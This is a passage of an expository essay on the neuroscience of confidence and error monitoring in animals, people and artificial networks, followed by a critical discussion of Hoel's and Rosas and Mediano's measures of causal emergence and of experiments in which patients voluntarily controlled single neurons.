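Brett Kagan and colleagues grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses indicated the position of the ball, and the activity of two regions of the culture moved the paddle. The culture received a predictable burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and irregular stimulation when it missed. In 2022 the team reported that the cultures' play improved within five minutes, while control conditions showed no such learning.

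The team wrote in the paper's title that the neurons "exhibit sentience", which they defined roughly as responding to sensory input through internal processes that adapt. The next year the neuroscientist Fuat Balcı and a large group of colleagues replied in the same journal, *Neuron*, that the results did not justify talk of sentience or intelligence. Their objection seems right, because the definition is so broad that the electric fish's prey-sensing pathway would probably meet it.

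The experiment in which cultured neurons controlled a paddle does not show self-monitoring. Equipment outside the dish determined whether the paddle had hit the ball and delivered the result as stimulation, and nobody showed that any cells registered a miss before that stimulation arrived. The culture is still worth comparing with a bee because the two have similar numbers of neurons. A bee's brain has specialised regions, senses and pathways that evolved together, while the cells in a culture connect largely as they happen to grow. A million neurons clearly cannot produce a bee's abilities unless they are suitably connected.

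### Confidence in single neurons

Adam Kepecs and colleagues (2008) trained rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. While the rats waited for the outcome, some neurons in their orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain above the eyes, fired differently after correct choices than after errors. Yeung and Summerfield explain that this difference held even when the mixtures were equally difficult, and that the rats' recent rewards did not account for it.

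Kepecs and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation for the neurons' activity than error detection. In their model, evidence for each side adds up until one total reaches a limit, and the neurons reflect the gap between the two totals at that moment. Suppose the limit is 10. If the losing total is 4, the gap is 6 and the choice is probably right. If it is 9, the gap is 1 and the choice could easily be wrong. Errors mostly follow small gaps, so the average gap differs between right and wrong choices even though nothing has detected a mistake. Fleming and Daw's first-order model produces a similar pattern.

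Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen (2009) gave monkeys a way to act on their confidence. A monkey watched moving dots and, after a delay, looked towards one of two targets to report their direction. On a random half of trials, a third target appeared during the delay and offered a smaller but certain reward. The monkeys chose this sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief. At the same motion strength, they were also more accurate when they declined the sure bet than when it was not offered. An explanation based on hard-looking stimuli, like the one for the bees, cannot account for that difference. Something inside the monkey that varied from trial to trial must have affected its choice, although Carruthers and Crystal's objection about internal cues still applies.

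Kiani and Shadlen recorded from neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. Their firing normally builds up for the target the monkey will choose and falls for the other. When the monkey took the sure bet, the firing stayed about halfway between those two levels. The same neurons seemed to carry both the decision and the monkey's confidence in it, and Kiani and Shadlen saw no need for a separate monitoring process. But Yeung and Summerfield point out that activity after the dots disappeared separately affected whether the monkey took the sure bet.

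When the monkeys could answer as soon as they were ready, the average activity of these parietal neurons reached nearly the same level just before every eye movement towards their target, whether the decision was easy or hard. The average therefore seems to contain no information about confidence. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found information about confidence in how individual neurons differ from the average. They reanalysed recordings from two monkeys that had completed nearly 18,000 trials in eight sessions, with between 54 and 203 neurons recorded at once.

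They sorted the neurons planning the eye movement into three groups. Just before the movement, one group fired more after strong motion and quick decisions, another fired more after slow decisions, and the third stayed about the same. Suppose the three groups fire at 30, 10 and 20 spikes per second after an easy decision, and at 10, 30 and 20 after a hard one. The average is 20 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the decision was easy or hard. Subtracting the second group's rate from the first group's does, because it gives 20 after the easy decision and −20 after the hard one.

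Zylberberg and Shadlen trained a simple weighted sum of the neurons' activity to predict whether each choice was correct. Given one correct choice and one error, it assigned the correct one a higher probability 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Eye position alone gave 57%. The average firing rates of the first two groups, just two numbers per trial, predicted accuracy as well as all the neurons together. The best weights for predicting accuracy were quite different from those for predicting the choice, although both signals came from the same cells and appeared at about the same time.

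In the usual race model, the winning side always ends at the limit, which implies that the losing side should contain more information about accuracy. Zylberberg and Shadlen found that the winning side contained more. They also showed that their signal behaves like human confidence. It is higher for correct choices and lower for slow ones. In older recordings from another experiment, it was also higher when the monkey chose the direction that was more common in that block of trials.

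However, the monkeys in the main experiment never reported their confidence, and the analysis does not show that their brains used this signal. It may have been information in the system that was not available to the system, a distinction Pasquali and colleagues borrowed. The signal may also reflect how much reward the monkey expected, since correct choices were rewarded. Still, using it would require little. The activity of a neuron excited by one group and inhibited by the other would give a fair estimate of whether the choice was right.

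### Removing confidence but not skill

If confidence depends on cells that the decision does not need, researchers should be able to impair confidence without impairing the decision. Yutaka Komura and colleagues did this in 2013 in the pulvinar, a visual part of the thalamus. Monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and could choose an "escape" option with a small reward. Pulvinar neurons fired less on trials when the monkeys escaped. When the researchers silenced part of the pulvinar with a drug, the monkeys escaped more often but judged the motion as well as before. Escapes increased only for stimuli on the side of the visual field opposite the silenced pulvinar, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys more cautious generally.

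In 2014 Armin Lak and colleagues silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in rats that had to wait an unpredictable time for a reward after making a choice. Rats usually wait longer when they have chosen correctly. With the region silenced, they chose as accurately as before, but their waiting time depended less closely on whether they were right. This is better evidence than Kepecs's recordings that the region contributes to the use of confidence, because recordings alone cannot show whether a signal has any effect.

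*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) used waiting time in a similar way with two monkeys. The monkeys judged which of two pictures had the higher resolution, then kept a hand on the screen for as long as they were willing to wait for a reward. On some days, the researchers applied a magnetic pulse to an area of the prefrontal cortex on each trial, and on other days a sham pulse. They measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones relative to how well it could, given the animal's accuracy.

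A pulse 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared lowered metacognitive efficiency in both monkeys but didn't change their accuracy, speed or average waiting time. The monkeys waited longer when they were right after sham pulses, but not after real ones, when they also gave up on more correct answers. A pulse 100 milliseconds after the response had no such effect. This difference helps rule out the noise or discomfort of the pulse as the cause. It also suggests that the prefrontal cortex contributes to confidence while the monkey is still deciding, rather than by reviewing the decision afterwards. Two monkeys are a small sample, though, and a pulse to a different region would have been a stronger comparison than a sham.

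The evidence from people is mixed. In 2010 Stephen Fleming and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of a visual task so that each of 32 volunteers was right about 71% of the time. The volunteers still differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and those who did better had more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex, just behind the forehead. Correlations between behaviour and brain structure in samples this small often fail to replicate. But in 2014 Fleming and colleagues tested seven patients with damage to this region. They performed the visual task as well as healthy people and patients with temporal lobe damage, but they judged their own accuracy less well. Their judgements were normal in an equivalent memory task.

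Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues reported in 2010 that magnetic stimulation of the human prefrontal cortex impaired metacognition, but Daniel Bor and colleagues found no such effect in 2017. Jaeger, Glim and colleagues scanned the brains of 24 volunteers for *Segregated Co-activation Patterns in the Emergence of Decision Confidence During Visual Perception* (2020) and found three separate sets of regions whose activity rose with confidence. Only the supplementary eye field, a frontal area that helps control eye movements, was also more active in people with higher metacognitive efficiency.

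The patients made normal judgements about their memory, which suggests that the damaged region is not a general monitor of the mind. Cai and colleagues also found that monkeys' metacognition about what they saw was largely separate from their metacognition about what they remembered. The cricket's separate neurons for sound and wind are a much simpler case of a nervous system with several limited monitors instead of a single general one.

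### Neurons that respond to errors

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Zhongzheng Fu and colleagues used such electrodes to record from single neurons while patients named the ink colour of words that spelled other colours, a task in which people make errors and usually notice. The team reported in 2019 that some neurons in the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, changed their firing after errors even though nobody had told the patients they were wrong. The signal appeared in one area of this cortex about 50 milliseconds before it appeared in another. In the second area, some of the activity predicted how much a patient would slow down on the next trial.

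This is probably the closest recordings have come to capturing the ability Rabbitt studied in the 1960s. The neurons respond to a person's own mistake, and their activity is linked to what the person does next, though only by correlation. But single neurons that respond to errors do not show that a few neurons can detect them, because the comparison between what the person did and what they should have done may happen elsewhere.

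Rabbitt's own explanation was first-order. He compared a decision to a committee in which later votes reveal that an early decision was wrong. Yeung and Summerfield report that people detect fewer of their errors when the stimulus is very brief or when the next one follows quickly, as this explanation predicts. Arbora Resulaj and colleagues asked people to report the motion of dots by moving a handle about 20 centimetres to a left or right target. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move, yet people sometimes changed direction on the way, more often from wrong to right than the reverse. They had no new evidence by then, so the later votes must have come from processing information that had already reached the brain.

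### Confidence from the decision network itself

Li and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network*, built a small simulated circuit that computes confidence while it decides. Two groups of neurons compete until one reaches 25 spikes per second, which settles the choice. Their activity rises faster on easy trials than on hard ones. A third group receives input from both, but its neurons become less responsive as they fire, so their activity depends mainly on how fast the input rises.

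A simplified version shows how this turns speed into confidence. Suppose the third group responds to the winning group's activity minus a copy that lags with a time constant of 100 milliseconds. If the activity climbs steadily to 25 in a quarter of a second, the copy has reached 15.8 by the time of the decision, and the difference is 9.2. If the climb takes a full second, the copy has reached 22.5, and the difference is 2.5. The deciding neurons end at the same level both times, but the third group responds more than three times as strongly to the fast decision. In Li and Wang's full simulation, the third group reproduced human confidence, while adding up the activity of the two deciding groups did not.

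Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, trained artificial networks to classify images and to predict whether each classification was correct. Although the training rewarded only accuracy in both tasks, the networks developed a bias also found in people, who are more confident when a picture has both a stronger signal and more noise, even if they are no more accurate. Such differences between confidence and accuracy had seemed to show that the brain calculates the two separately, but both of the networks' outputs relied on the same internal variable. Webb and colleagues traced the bias to the training images, which varied in contrast. For images like these, the bias is a sensible way to estimate confidence.

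Such a bias is therefore weak evidence for separate systems, but the models still include some form of monitor. Li and Wang added a group of confidence neurons and describe the result as second-order, and Webb and colleagues gave their networks an extra output and trained it to predict errors. In both, the decision process already contains the information the monitor needs, and a small addition makes it usable. This is compatible with the experiments in which drugs or magnetic pulses impaired confidence but not accuracy, because the drugs and pulses may have disturbed the reading of the signal, wherever the signal comes from.

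Neither model fully explains how people notice mistakes. Li and Wang's circuit forms its confidence by the time it decides, so it cannot use evidence that arrives later. Li and Wang acknowledge that it does not reproduce error detection. A more complete model would probably need both a confidence signal and continued processing after the choice.

### Separating size from wiring

Marking a sensation as self-caused can take as little as one pair of neurons. Learning to predict the sensation takes a larger circuit, which fish have. The evidence that animals have selective confidence in their own choices is much stronger for rats, monkeys and people than for bees, and a rat has roughly 200 million neurons. The evidence that brain damage can reduce metacognition about vision while leaving metacognition about memory intact comes from people, as does the evidence for neurons that respond to unannounced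 errors in the colour-naming task.

That pattern is weak evidence that confidence needs a large brain. Researchers have mostly looked for confidence in animals that can learn to bet while carrying electrodes. Large brains also differ from small ones in their wiring, so comparing species cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of wiring. Zylberberg and Shadlen's analysis suggests that once a brain can make a decision, judging that decision may need only a few extra connections.

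Bees would be a good place to start. Researchers could offer the exit on a random half of trials and compare accuracy on identical stimuli with and without it, as Kiani and Shadlen did with monkeys. If the bees passed, researchers could then silence candidate monitoring neurons and see whether the bees still chose as accurately but no longer used the exit selectively. That result would show that a million neurons with the right connections are enough for self-monitoring.

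Artificial networks would allow a direct test, because experimenters can change their size and wiring independently. They could train networks of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units to choose left, choose right or decline. In half of the networks, a few units would receive the activity of the deciding units and control the option to decline. The other half would have the same number of units and connections but not this wiring. The experimenters would match all the networks for accuracy, then add noise to the deciding units without changing the stimuli. A network that monitors itself should decline more often, and mainly on trials it would have got wrong.

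If wiring matters most, the smallest networks with the monitoring units should do better than the largest ones without them. If size matters most, the networks without monitoring units should improve as they grow, and the smallest networks should fail with either design. The large networks might also succeed by developing their own monitoring units during training. Experimenters could look for such units and silence them. If the network then chose as well as before but declined at random, size would have helped only by making the right wiring easier to learn.

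## Measuring whether a whole predicts or causes more than its parts

Varying a network's size and wiring separately would show which networks monitor themselves, but not whether a whole network causes anything that its units don't. List and Menzies proposed a difference-making test for this in reply to Kim, and under that test the answer can vary from one brain to the next.

Two groups of researchers have tried to calculate whether a whole predicts or causes more than its parts. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues compare descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail to find which has the strongest causal links. Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues ask whether a property of the whole predicts something that no single part predicts.

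### Setting every state equally often

Hoel and two co-authors introduced their theory of causal emergence in 2013, and *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) develops it further. The theory's measure, effective information, is based on a thought experiment in which one sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and lets it run for one step. Effective information is how much the next state reveals about the starting state, in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

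Take a system with four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves at random to A, B or C, with a probability of 1/3 each. From D it stays at D. If one sets the four states equally often, each also turns up a quarter of the time at the next step. Setting D raises the probability of D from 1/4 to 1, which is worth log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Setting A raises the probabilities of A, B and C from 1/4 to 1/3, which is worth only log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and the same goes for setting B or C. The average is

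(0.415 + 0.415 + 0.415 + 2) / 4 = 0.81 bits

A coarser description treats A, B and C as a single state, G. G always leads to G, and D always leads to D. If an experimenter sets the system to G and D equally often, they can tell from the next state which one they set, so the effective information is 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits more than in the finer description, and Hoel calls this gain causal emergence.

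Two things can lower effective information. One is noise. Determinism is 1 if every state has a single certain successor and 0 if every state can lead anywhere with equal probability. The other is convergence, when several states lead to the same successor, so the successor does not reveal which of them came before. Degeneracy measures convergence. It is 0 if the successors are spread evenly over all the states and 1 if every state leads to the same one. For a system with n states,

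effective information = log₂(n) × (determinism − degeneracy)

In the example, determinism is 0.41 and degeneracy is 0, so the effective information is 2 × 0.41, or 0.81 bits. If A, B and C instead all led to A with certainty, there would be no noise and determinism would be 1. But degeneracy would be 0.59, so the effective information would again be 0.81 bits. Grouping A, B and C into one state raises it to 1 bit in both cases.

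In *now published my new theory of emergence*, Hoel compares grouping to error correction. If a telephone line garbles one digit in ten, the sender can repeat each digit three times and let the receiver take the majority, which cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Grouping makes causal links more reliable in a similar way, because it no longer matters which exact state within the group occurs. The comparison also suggests a drawback, since a line that repeats digits carries fewer messages.

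### The dispute over equal odds

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the gain a "normalization trick". (The second half of the post, where he claims to have changed his mind, is political satire.) He objects that Hoel runs a different experiment at each scale. At the lower scale, Hoel sets A, B, C and D equally often, so G is set three-quarters of the time. At the higher scale, he sets G and D equally often, so D is set half the time and A, B and C a sixth of the time each.

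| How often one sets A, B, C and D | Information with four states | Information with G and D |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 each | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the 0.81 bits for four states in the top row with the 1 bit for G and D in the bottom row. Within each row, the coarser description gains nothing. When the odds are the same at both scales, it can never score higher, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out the group.

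Hoel, in *a primer on causal emergence*, replies that Aaronson's alternative has absurd results. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, one would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of atomic arrangements that count as each. Experimenters instead try both positions equally often, as in a randomised trial. Hoel thinks a better criticism would be that nobody has proved that effective information is the uniquely right measure of causation.

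Hoel's reply is a good defence of using equal odds to test a switch, but a weaker defence of comparing scales. The extra 0.19 bits come from changing the experiment, so they don't show that G does anything that A, B and C don't.

Hoel also assumes equal odds within a group, so he sets the system to G by averaging over setting it to A, B and C. Averaging makes no difference here because the three states behave identically, but his theory can also group states that behave differently. In one of his examples, seven of eight states have different odds of what comes next, and grouping them still raises effective information from 0.81 bits to 1. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines illustrated the problem with total cholesterol, which consists of two types that may have opposite effects on heart disease. Raising the total has no definite effect until one specifies the mix. Assuming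 an equal mix would give a definite answer, but that answer might not hold for any patient.

The result can also depend on how many time steps are measured. Suppose A leads to B, B leads to C, and C and D each stay as they are. Over one step, the four states have 1.5 bits of effective information, and no grouping has more. Over two steps, A, B and C all end at C, so the four states have 0.81 bits, while grouping the first three gives 1 bit. Causal emergence therefore appears over two steps but not over one, though the system's rules are the same. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the measure finds the scale at which the system's causes really operate, but it need not trouble someone who wants a convenient description for a particular purpose. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, examines the theory philosophically. If giving the states equal odds only represents what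 an investigator doesn't know, an investigator who knows more should be free to use other odds, and may then find a different best scale.

### The 2025 version

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revises the theory for two reasons. The first version depended on giving every state equal odds and missed some cases of emergence. It also picked out a single best scale, whereas a brain seems to work at several, from neurons to whole regions.

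In one case that the first version misses, a system has eight states in two groups of four and moves at random within whichever group it starts in. Effective information is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so the first version detects no causal emergence, even though the system's next group is perfectly predictable and its next state is not. The new version removes log₂(n) from the formula, leaving determinism minus degeneracy, which rises from 0.33 to 1 when the states are grouped.

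The new version also adds up the gains along a path from fine to coarse. In the system with states A, B, C and D, the score is 0.41 at the finest scale. Grouping A with B raises it to 0.58, and adding C to the group raises it to 1, so the two steps contribute 0.17 and 0.42. Hoel calls the evenness of these contributions emergent complexity and calculates it as an entropy, which here is 0.87 bits out of a possible 1. The finest scale keeps its 0.41, so the coarser scales add to its causal contribution rather than replace it. Hoel considers this a better answer to the exclusion argument than his first, in which one scale excluded all the others.

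Equal odds are now recommended but not required. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, compared over a dozen measures of causation from different fields and found that they share the ingredients of sufficiency (how reliably a cause produces its effect) and necessity (how rarely the effect occurs without it). Hoel reports that coarse scales can score higher even when one uses the actual frequencies of the states at both scales.

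The four-state system suggests that this does not answer Aaronson. With the matched odds in the top row of the table, both descriptions carry 0.81 bits. If both terms are weighted by those odds, determinism minus degeneracy equals this information divided by the most that each description could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. The four-state description therefore scores 0.41 and the coarse one 0.81. The coarse description scores higher because its maximum is lower.

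The new score can even be higher for a description that discards most of the effective information. Suppose the eight states are again in two groups, but each state now stays put 91% of the time and moves to each of the other three in its group 3% of the time. Grouping the states reduces the effective information from 2.42 bits to 1 but raises the score from 0.81 to 1. Hoel says that researchers who want a detailed model can bring the size term back, but they then have to decide again how much weight to give detail.

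The measure is still useful for describing neurons. In Hoel's example, a signal arriving at a neuron may reliably make it fire without determining which ions cross the membrane, because the ions' movements are noisy. "The signal made it fire" is therefore a more reliable causal claim than any claim about the exact ions. Kim could agree, since he accepted that levels of description can help with explanation. Hoel says higher levels can be fully reducible to lower ones. He also concedes that causal emergence disappears if each exact state always leads to one particular next state and no two states lead to the same one, as in the classical mechanics of an isolated system. But he argues that hardly any scientific model is like this, and that a model of the whole universe would leave nobody outside it to intervene.

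### Information that no single part carries

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, object that giving every state equal odds gives weight to transitions a system may never make, and that researchers seldom have the full table of transition probabilities. Their method can use recordings of what a system does, but causation then means only that the past of one variable helps to predict the future of another.

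When two parts help to predict a third, the method divides the information they provide into three kinds. Redundant information is available from either part alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. A property V of the whole is causally emergent if it predicts something about the system's future that no single part predicts. Rosas and colleagues call this downward causation when V predicts the future of a particular part, and causal decoupling when V predicts the future of a collective property through information that no single part carries, either now or in the future.

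These definitions are hard to apply directly to large systems, so the team also gives three quantities that are easier to calculate. Write I(a; b) for the information that a gives about b, Xⱼ for the state of part j now, and a prime (′) for the next step:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ; V′)

Δ = the largest value, over all parts j, of I(V; X′ⱼ) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; X′ⱼ)

Γ = the largest value, over all parts j, of I(V; X′ⱼ)

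A positive Ψ is enough to establish causal emergence, and a positive Δ is enough for downward causation. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, there is causal decoupling.

Two systems, each with two bits and four equally likely starting states, show how this works. In both, V is the parity, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ.

The first system keeps its parity and randomises everything else. From 00 or 11 it goes to 00 or 11 with equal probability, and from 01 or 10 it goes to 01 or 10. The current parity determines the next, so I(V; V′) is 1 bit. Either bit alone gives no information about the parity, so Ψ is 1. The parity gives no information about the next value of either bit, so Γ is 0. This is causal decoupling, in which a collective property persists although it can't be predicted from one bit or used to predict one bit. Rosas and colleagues call such a property a "statistical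 ghost". Under Hoel's first version, there is no emergence here, because the effective information is 1 bit for both the four states and the two parities.

In the second system, the first bit becomes the exclusive-or of both bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit becomes random.

| Bits now | First bit next | Second bit next |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | random |
| 01 | 1 | random |
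| 10 | 1 | random |
| 11 | 0 | random |

The parity determines the next value of the first bit exactly, while neither bit alone gives any information about it. Δ is therefore 1, which counts as downward causation. The next parity is random, so Ψ is 0 even though the system meets the definition of causal emergence. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey of these methods, points out that the three criteria are sufficient conditions and not a definitive test.

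### A gate with two inputs

In the second system, two bits feed an exclusive-or gate, which sets one of them. The gate is an ordinary electronic component that engineers can build from four simpler gates. Anyone who knows both bits and the rule can predict the result, just as anyone who knew the weights could predict the recall in Hopfield's four-unit memory. "Downward causation" here seems to be another name for two parts acting jointly on a third thing, and Kim never denied that parts can act jointly.

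If 98 unconnected bits are added to the original two, the parity of the first two is still a property of the system and still predicts the first bit, which no single bit does. The 100-bit system therefore shows downward causation by the same criterion, although 98 of its bits do nothing. The definitions of Rosas and colleagues work for groups of any chosen size, so requiring information that no pair of parts has would exclude this case. But a gate with three inputs would still meet that stricter requirement.

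The result also depends on what counts as a part. If one describes the first system by its parity and its second bit, instead of by its two bits, the parity becomes one of the parts. It copies itself at every step while the other part varies at random, so there is no synergy and nothing is emergent. Rosas and colleagues accept this and say that emergence is always relative to a chosen division into parts. In a brain, neurons are a more natural choice of parts than the signals from electrodes that each pick up thousands of neurons at once.

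None of this makes the mathematics wrong. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system can have a causally emergent property only if its parts are synergistic in predicting its future, so the close link with synergy is intentional. They also say that their theory is about prediction, not about whether one can explain the whole from its parts. Their small examples are not even weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because one can work them out without a simulation. The measure can usefully show an experimenter that studying parts one at a time will miss something, but this is much less than Sperry claimed.

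Hoel objects instead that a measure of causation should not depend on how often each state occurs. A bit that always copies itself has perfect causal control over its next value, but if it equals 1 in 99% of recordings, its present value gives only 0.08 bits of information about the next one. Each side accuses the other of using the wrong probabilities, and both have a point, because recorded frequencies can hide what a mechanism would do and equal probabilities can include events that never happen.

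### Reaching monkeys and patients with brain injuries

Rosas and colleagues applied their criteria to recordings from macaques reaching for objects. The main text does not give the number of animals. A grid of 64 electrodes lay on the left side of the brain, and cameras tracked the right wrist. The team trained a decoder to estimate the wrist's position from the electrode signals and used its output as V. Over 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275 and Γ was 0.049, and Ψ stayed positive up to about 0.2 seconds. They concluded that the brain's information about movement is an emergent feature of its activity, and described the analysis as a proof of concept.

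Ψ can be positive even when the electrodes' signals do not interact. Take V to be the average of 64 independent Gaussian signals, each of which correlates at 0.99 with its own value one step later. The average gives 2.83 bits of information about the next average. Each signal alone gives 0.011 bits, which sums to 0.71 bits over all 64, so Ψ is 2.1. Γ is only 0.011. Slow, unconnected signals can thus produce the same pattern as the monkey data, a large Ψ with a small Γ.

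The team's control is therefore more informative than the positive value of Ψ. They shuffled the wrist positions in time and retrained the decoder, which left the brain signals as slow as before but broke their link with movement. Ψ was significantly lower with the shuffled positions. This suggests that the movement-related combination of signals is special in some way, but not that it acts on the underlying neurons.

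Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If 100 neurons all carry the same half a bit of information about the next value of V, Ψ subtracts it 100 times and comes out far below zero. Cortical neurons often carry overlapping information, so a negative Ψ is weak evidence about whether a brain has emergent properties. Researchers are still working on better ways to estimate such quantities, for example in the January 2026 preprint *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*.

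Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2023), in *Reduced emergent character of neural dynamics in patients with a disrupted connectome*, applied the full decomposition to brain scans of 18 healthy people and 22 patients with lasting disorders of consciousness after brain injury. (The results section gives 21 patients, but the methods section and the reported statistics fit 22.) Ten patients showed no behavioural sign of awareness, and the others showed minimal or intermittent signs. For every pair among 234 brain regions, the researchers estimated the most that any collective property of the pair could predict beyond what either region predicted alone. They averaged this "emergence capacity" over all pairs.

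Capacity was higher in the healthy group than in either patient group. Group membership accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in capacity between people (F(2, 37) = 26.08). The two patient groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.072). Patients differed from healthy people in downward causation but not in causal decoupling. This difference appeared over two seconds, the shortest interval the scans allowed, but was not significant over eight.

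Luppi and colleagues then simulated brain activity on the average wiring of each group, 40 times per group. Capacity was highest with the healthy wiring and lowest with the unresponsive patients' wiring. Changes in wiring are therefore enough to produce the pattern in the model.

"Downward causation" in this experiment means that two regions together predict one of them better than either does alone. The experiment did not test whether the state of an entire brain predicts more than its regions do, and Luppi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet handle all regions at once. The scans also differed in length, at 10 minutes for patients and just over 5 for healthy people. Short recordings tend to inflate estimates of information, so unless the analysis matched the lengths, this would have raised the healthy group's figures. The simulations provide some support that doesn't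 depend on the length of those scans. The results suggest that severe brain injury reduces how much regions predict jointly, but they don't show that the lost synergy is why the patients are unresponsive.

### Monitoring without synergy

A system can score highly on these measures without monitoring itself. The two-bit system that keeps its parity has the highest Ψ possible for two bits, but nothing in it uses the parity to evaluate or adjust its behavior. In Hoel's theory, grouping states A, B and C raises the score because they are interchangeable, but no part of the system registers which group its current state belongs to.

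A simple form of self-monitoring can also occur without emergence by either measure. In a two-cell version of the cricket's corollary discharge, one cell copies a motor command and the other damps hearing when the first is active. Each cell's next state depends on a single cell, so there is no synergy, and if the copying is exact, grouping states gains nothing. Both measures quantify how strongly states predict one another, whatever those states represent, so neither can distinguish a signal about the system's own errors from one about the weather.

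Researchers could still apply the measures to a monitor they had already identified by other means. For example, Fu and colleagues recorded medial frontal neurons while patients named ink colours. V could be the weighted sum of those neurons' activity that best separates errors from correct responses. Researchers could then test whether V predicts the slowing on the next trial better than the neurons do individually. If it did, that would show that the error signal is spread across cells, as Zylberberg and Shadlen found for confidence in monkeys. To show that V also causes the slowing, researchers would have to change V during the task.

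## Experiments in which the state of the whole brain changes single neurons

In 2010, researchers reported that twelve people with epilepsy had raised and lowered the firing of single neurons in their own brains by thinking about pictures. Few experiments come closer to Sperry's description of a mental state directing the impulses of particular cells. Other researchers have found that weak electric fields of the kind that groups of neurons produce can change when a single neuron fires. In both cases, a larger-scale state seems to affect single neurons, but it is less clear that this is a whole acting on its own parts.

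### Choosing between two pictures

In *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons*, Cerf and colleagues (2010) studied patients in Los Angeles who were waiting for surgery and, like those in Fu's study of errors, already had electrodes deep in their brains. They used these electrodes to record from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. They showed each patient about 100 pictures of familiar people, places and things, and looked for neurons that responded strongly to just one picture, such as a photograph of Marilyn Monroe. For each patient, they chose four such neurons, each responding to a different picture.

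Each trial began with one of the four pictures, the target. The patient then saw the target overlaid with one of the other pictures, each half faded, and had ten seconds to make the target fully visible and the other picture disappear by thinking about the target. Every tenth of a second, a computer decoded the firing of the four neurons and adjusted the mixture.

Patients succeeded in around 70% of trials, often on the first attempt. They raised the firing of some neurons while lowering that of others. When the researchers removed the on-screen feedback, the success rate fell below one third, according to Abbott in *'Marilyn Monroe' neuron aids mind control*.

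The control shows that the feedback mattered, and the feedback may have caused most of the change in the pictures. A neuron that responds to Monroe presumably also fires more as her picture becomes clearer. If her picture got slightly ahead by chance, the neuron would fire more and the computer would make the picture clearer still. But this loop alone should favour the target and the other picture about equally often. The patients succeeded well over half the time, so the instruction must have made a difference. Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought* also reports that patients could recover when the wrong picture made up 90% of the mixture, even though the loop would then have been making that picture clearer.

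Two members of the team described the result differently. Moran Cerf told Abbott that the brain can override what the environment offers "with its internal deliberations", which is close to how Sperry spoke. Christof Koch, quoted by Caltech, referred only to parts of the brain. He said that the part that stores the instruction to think of Bill Clinton "reaches into the medial temporal lobe", excites the neurons for Clinton, suppresses those for George Bush, and leaves most other neurons there alone.

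Koch's version fits better with one neuron speeding up while another slowed down, which a general state of effort or attention would not explain by itself. But the experiment didn't test his version either, because the team recorded in the temporal lobe and did not trace the signal back to where the brain holds the instruction.

On Craver and Bechtel's view, if thinking of Clinton partly consists in the firing of the Clinton neurons, the thought cannot also cause that firing, so some of what looks like control here is not causation. A defender of Sperry can reply that the patient decided to think of Clinton before those neurons began firing faster. The delay makes it coherent to say that the decision caused the firing, as in Kim's example of walking to the kitchen, because the later firing is not part of the earlier decision. But the delay doesn't answer the exclusion argument, because the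 activity of all the patient's neurons at the moment of decision, together with what was on the screen, was presumably enough to produce the later firing.

The difference-making test better supports the claim that the thought changed the neuron's firing. Some patients pictured the target, some repeated its name aloud, some fixed their gaze on a detail of the image, and some concentrated on fading the other picture. These strategies must involve different neural activity, yet patients using different ones learned the task. This suggests that the aim of bringing up Clinton's picture mattered more than how a brain carried it out. The evidence would be stronger if one patient had used all the strategies with the same neuron and changed its firing by the same amount each time.

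Control over single neurons extends beyond people and beyond memory. From the late 1960s, Eberhard Fetz trained monkeys to change the firing of individual neurons in the motor cortex by rewarding them when they did so, as *Volitional enhancement of firing synchrony and oscillation by neuronal operant conditioning* describes. In *Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain* (2021), 11 people with epilepsy tried to move a block on a screen by changing the firing of one arbitrarily chosen neuron. Some of them improved within a single session, and as they did, the chosen neuron became less correlated with its neighbours. This is hard to describe as a whole region changing the firing of all its neurons together.

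Corlier, Valderrama and colleagues (2016), in *Voluntary control of intracortical oscillations for reconfiguration of network activity*, instead trained seven patients to control a collective rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second. They recorded from fine electrodes at the same time and found that the rate and timing of nearby neurons' firing changed. A patient can strengthen a rhythm only by changing the firing of the neurons that produce it, so the experiment cannot show whether the rhythm caused the changes in firing or simply consisted of them.

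### Electric fields in slices of brain

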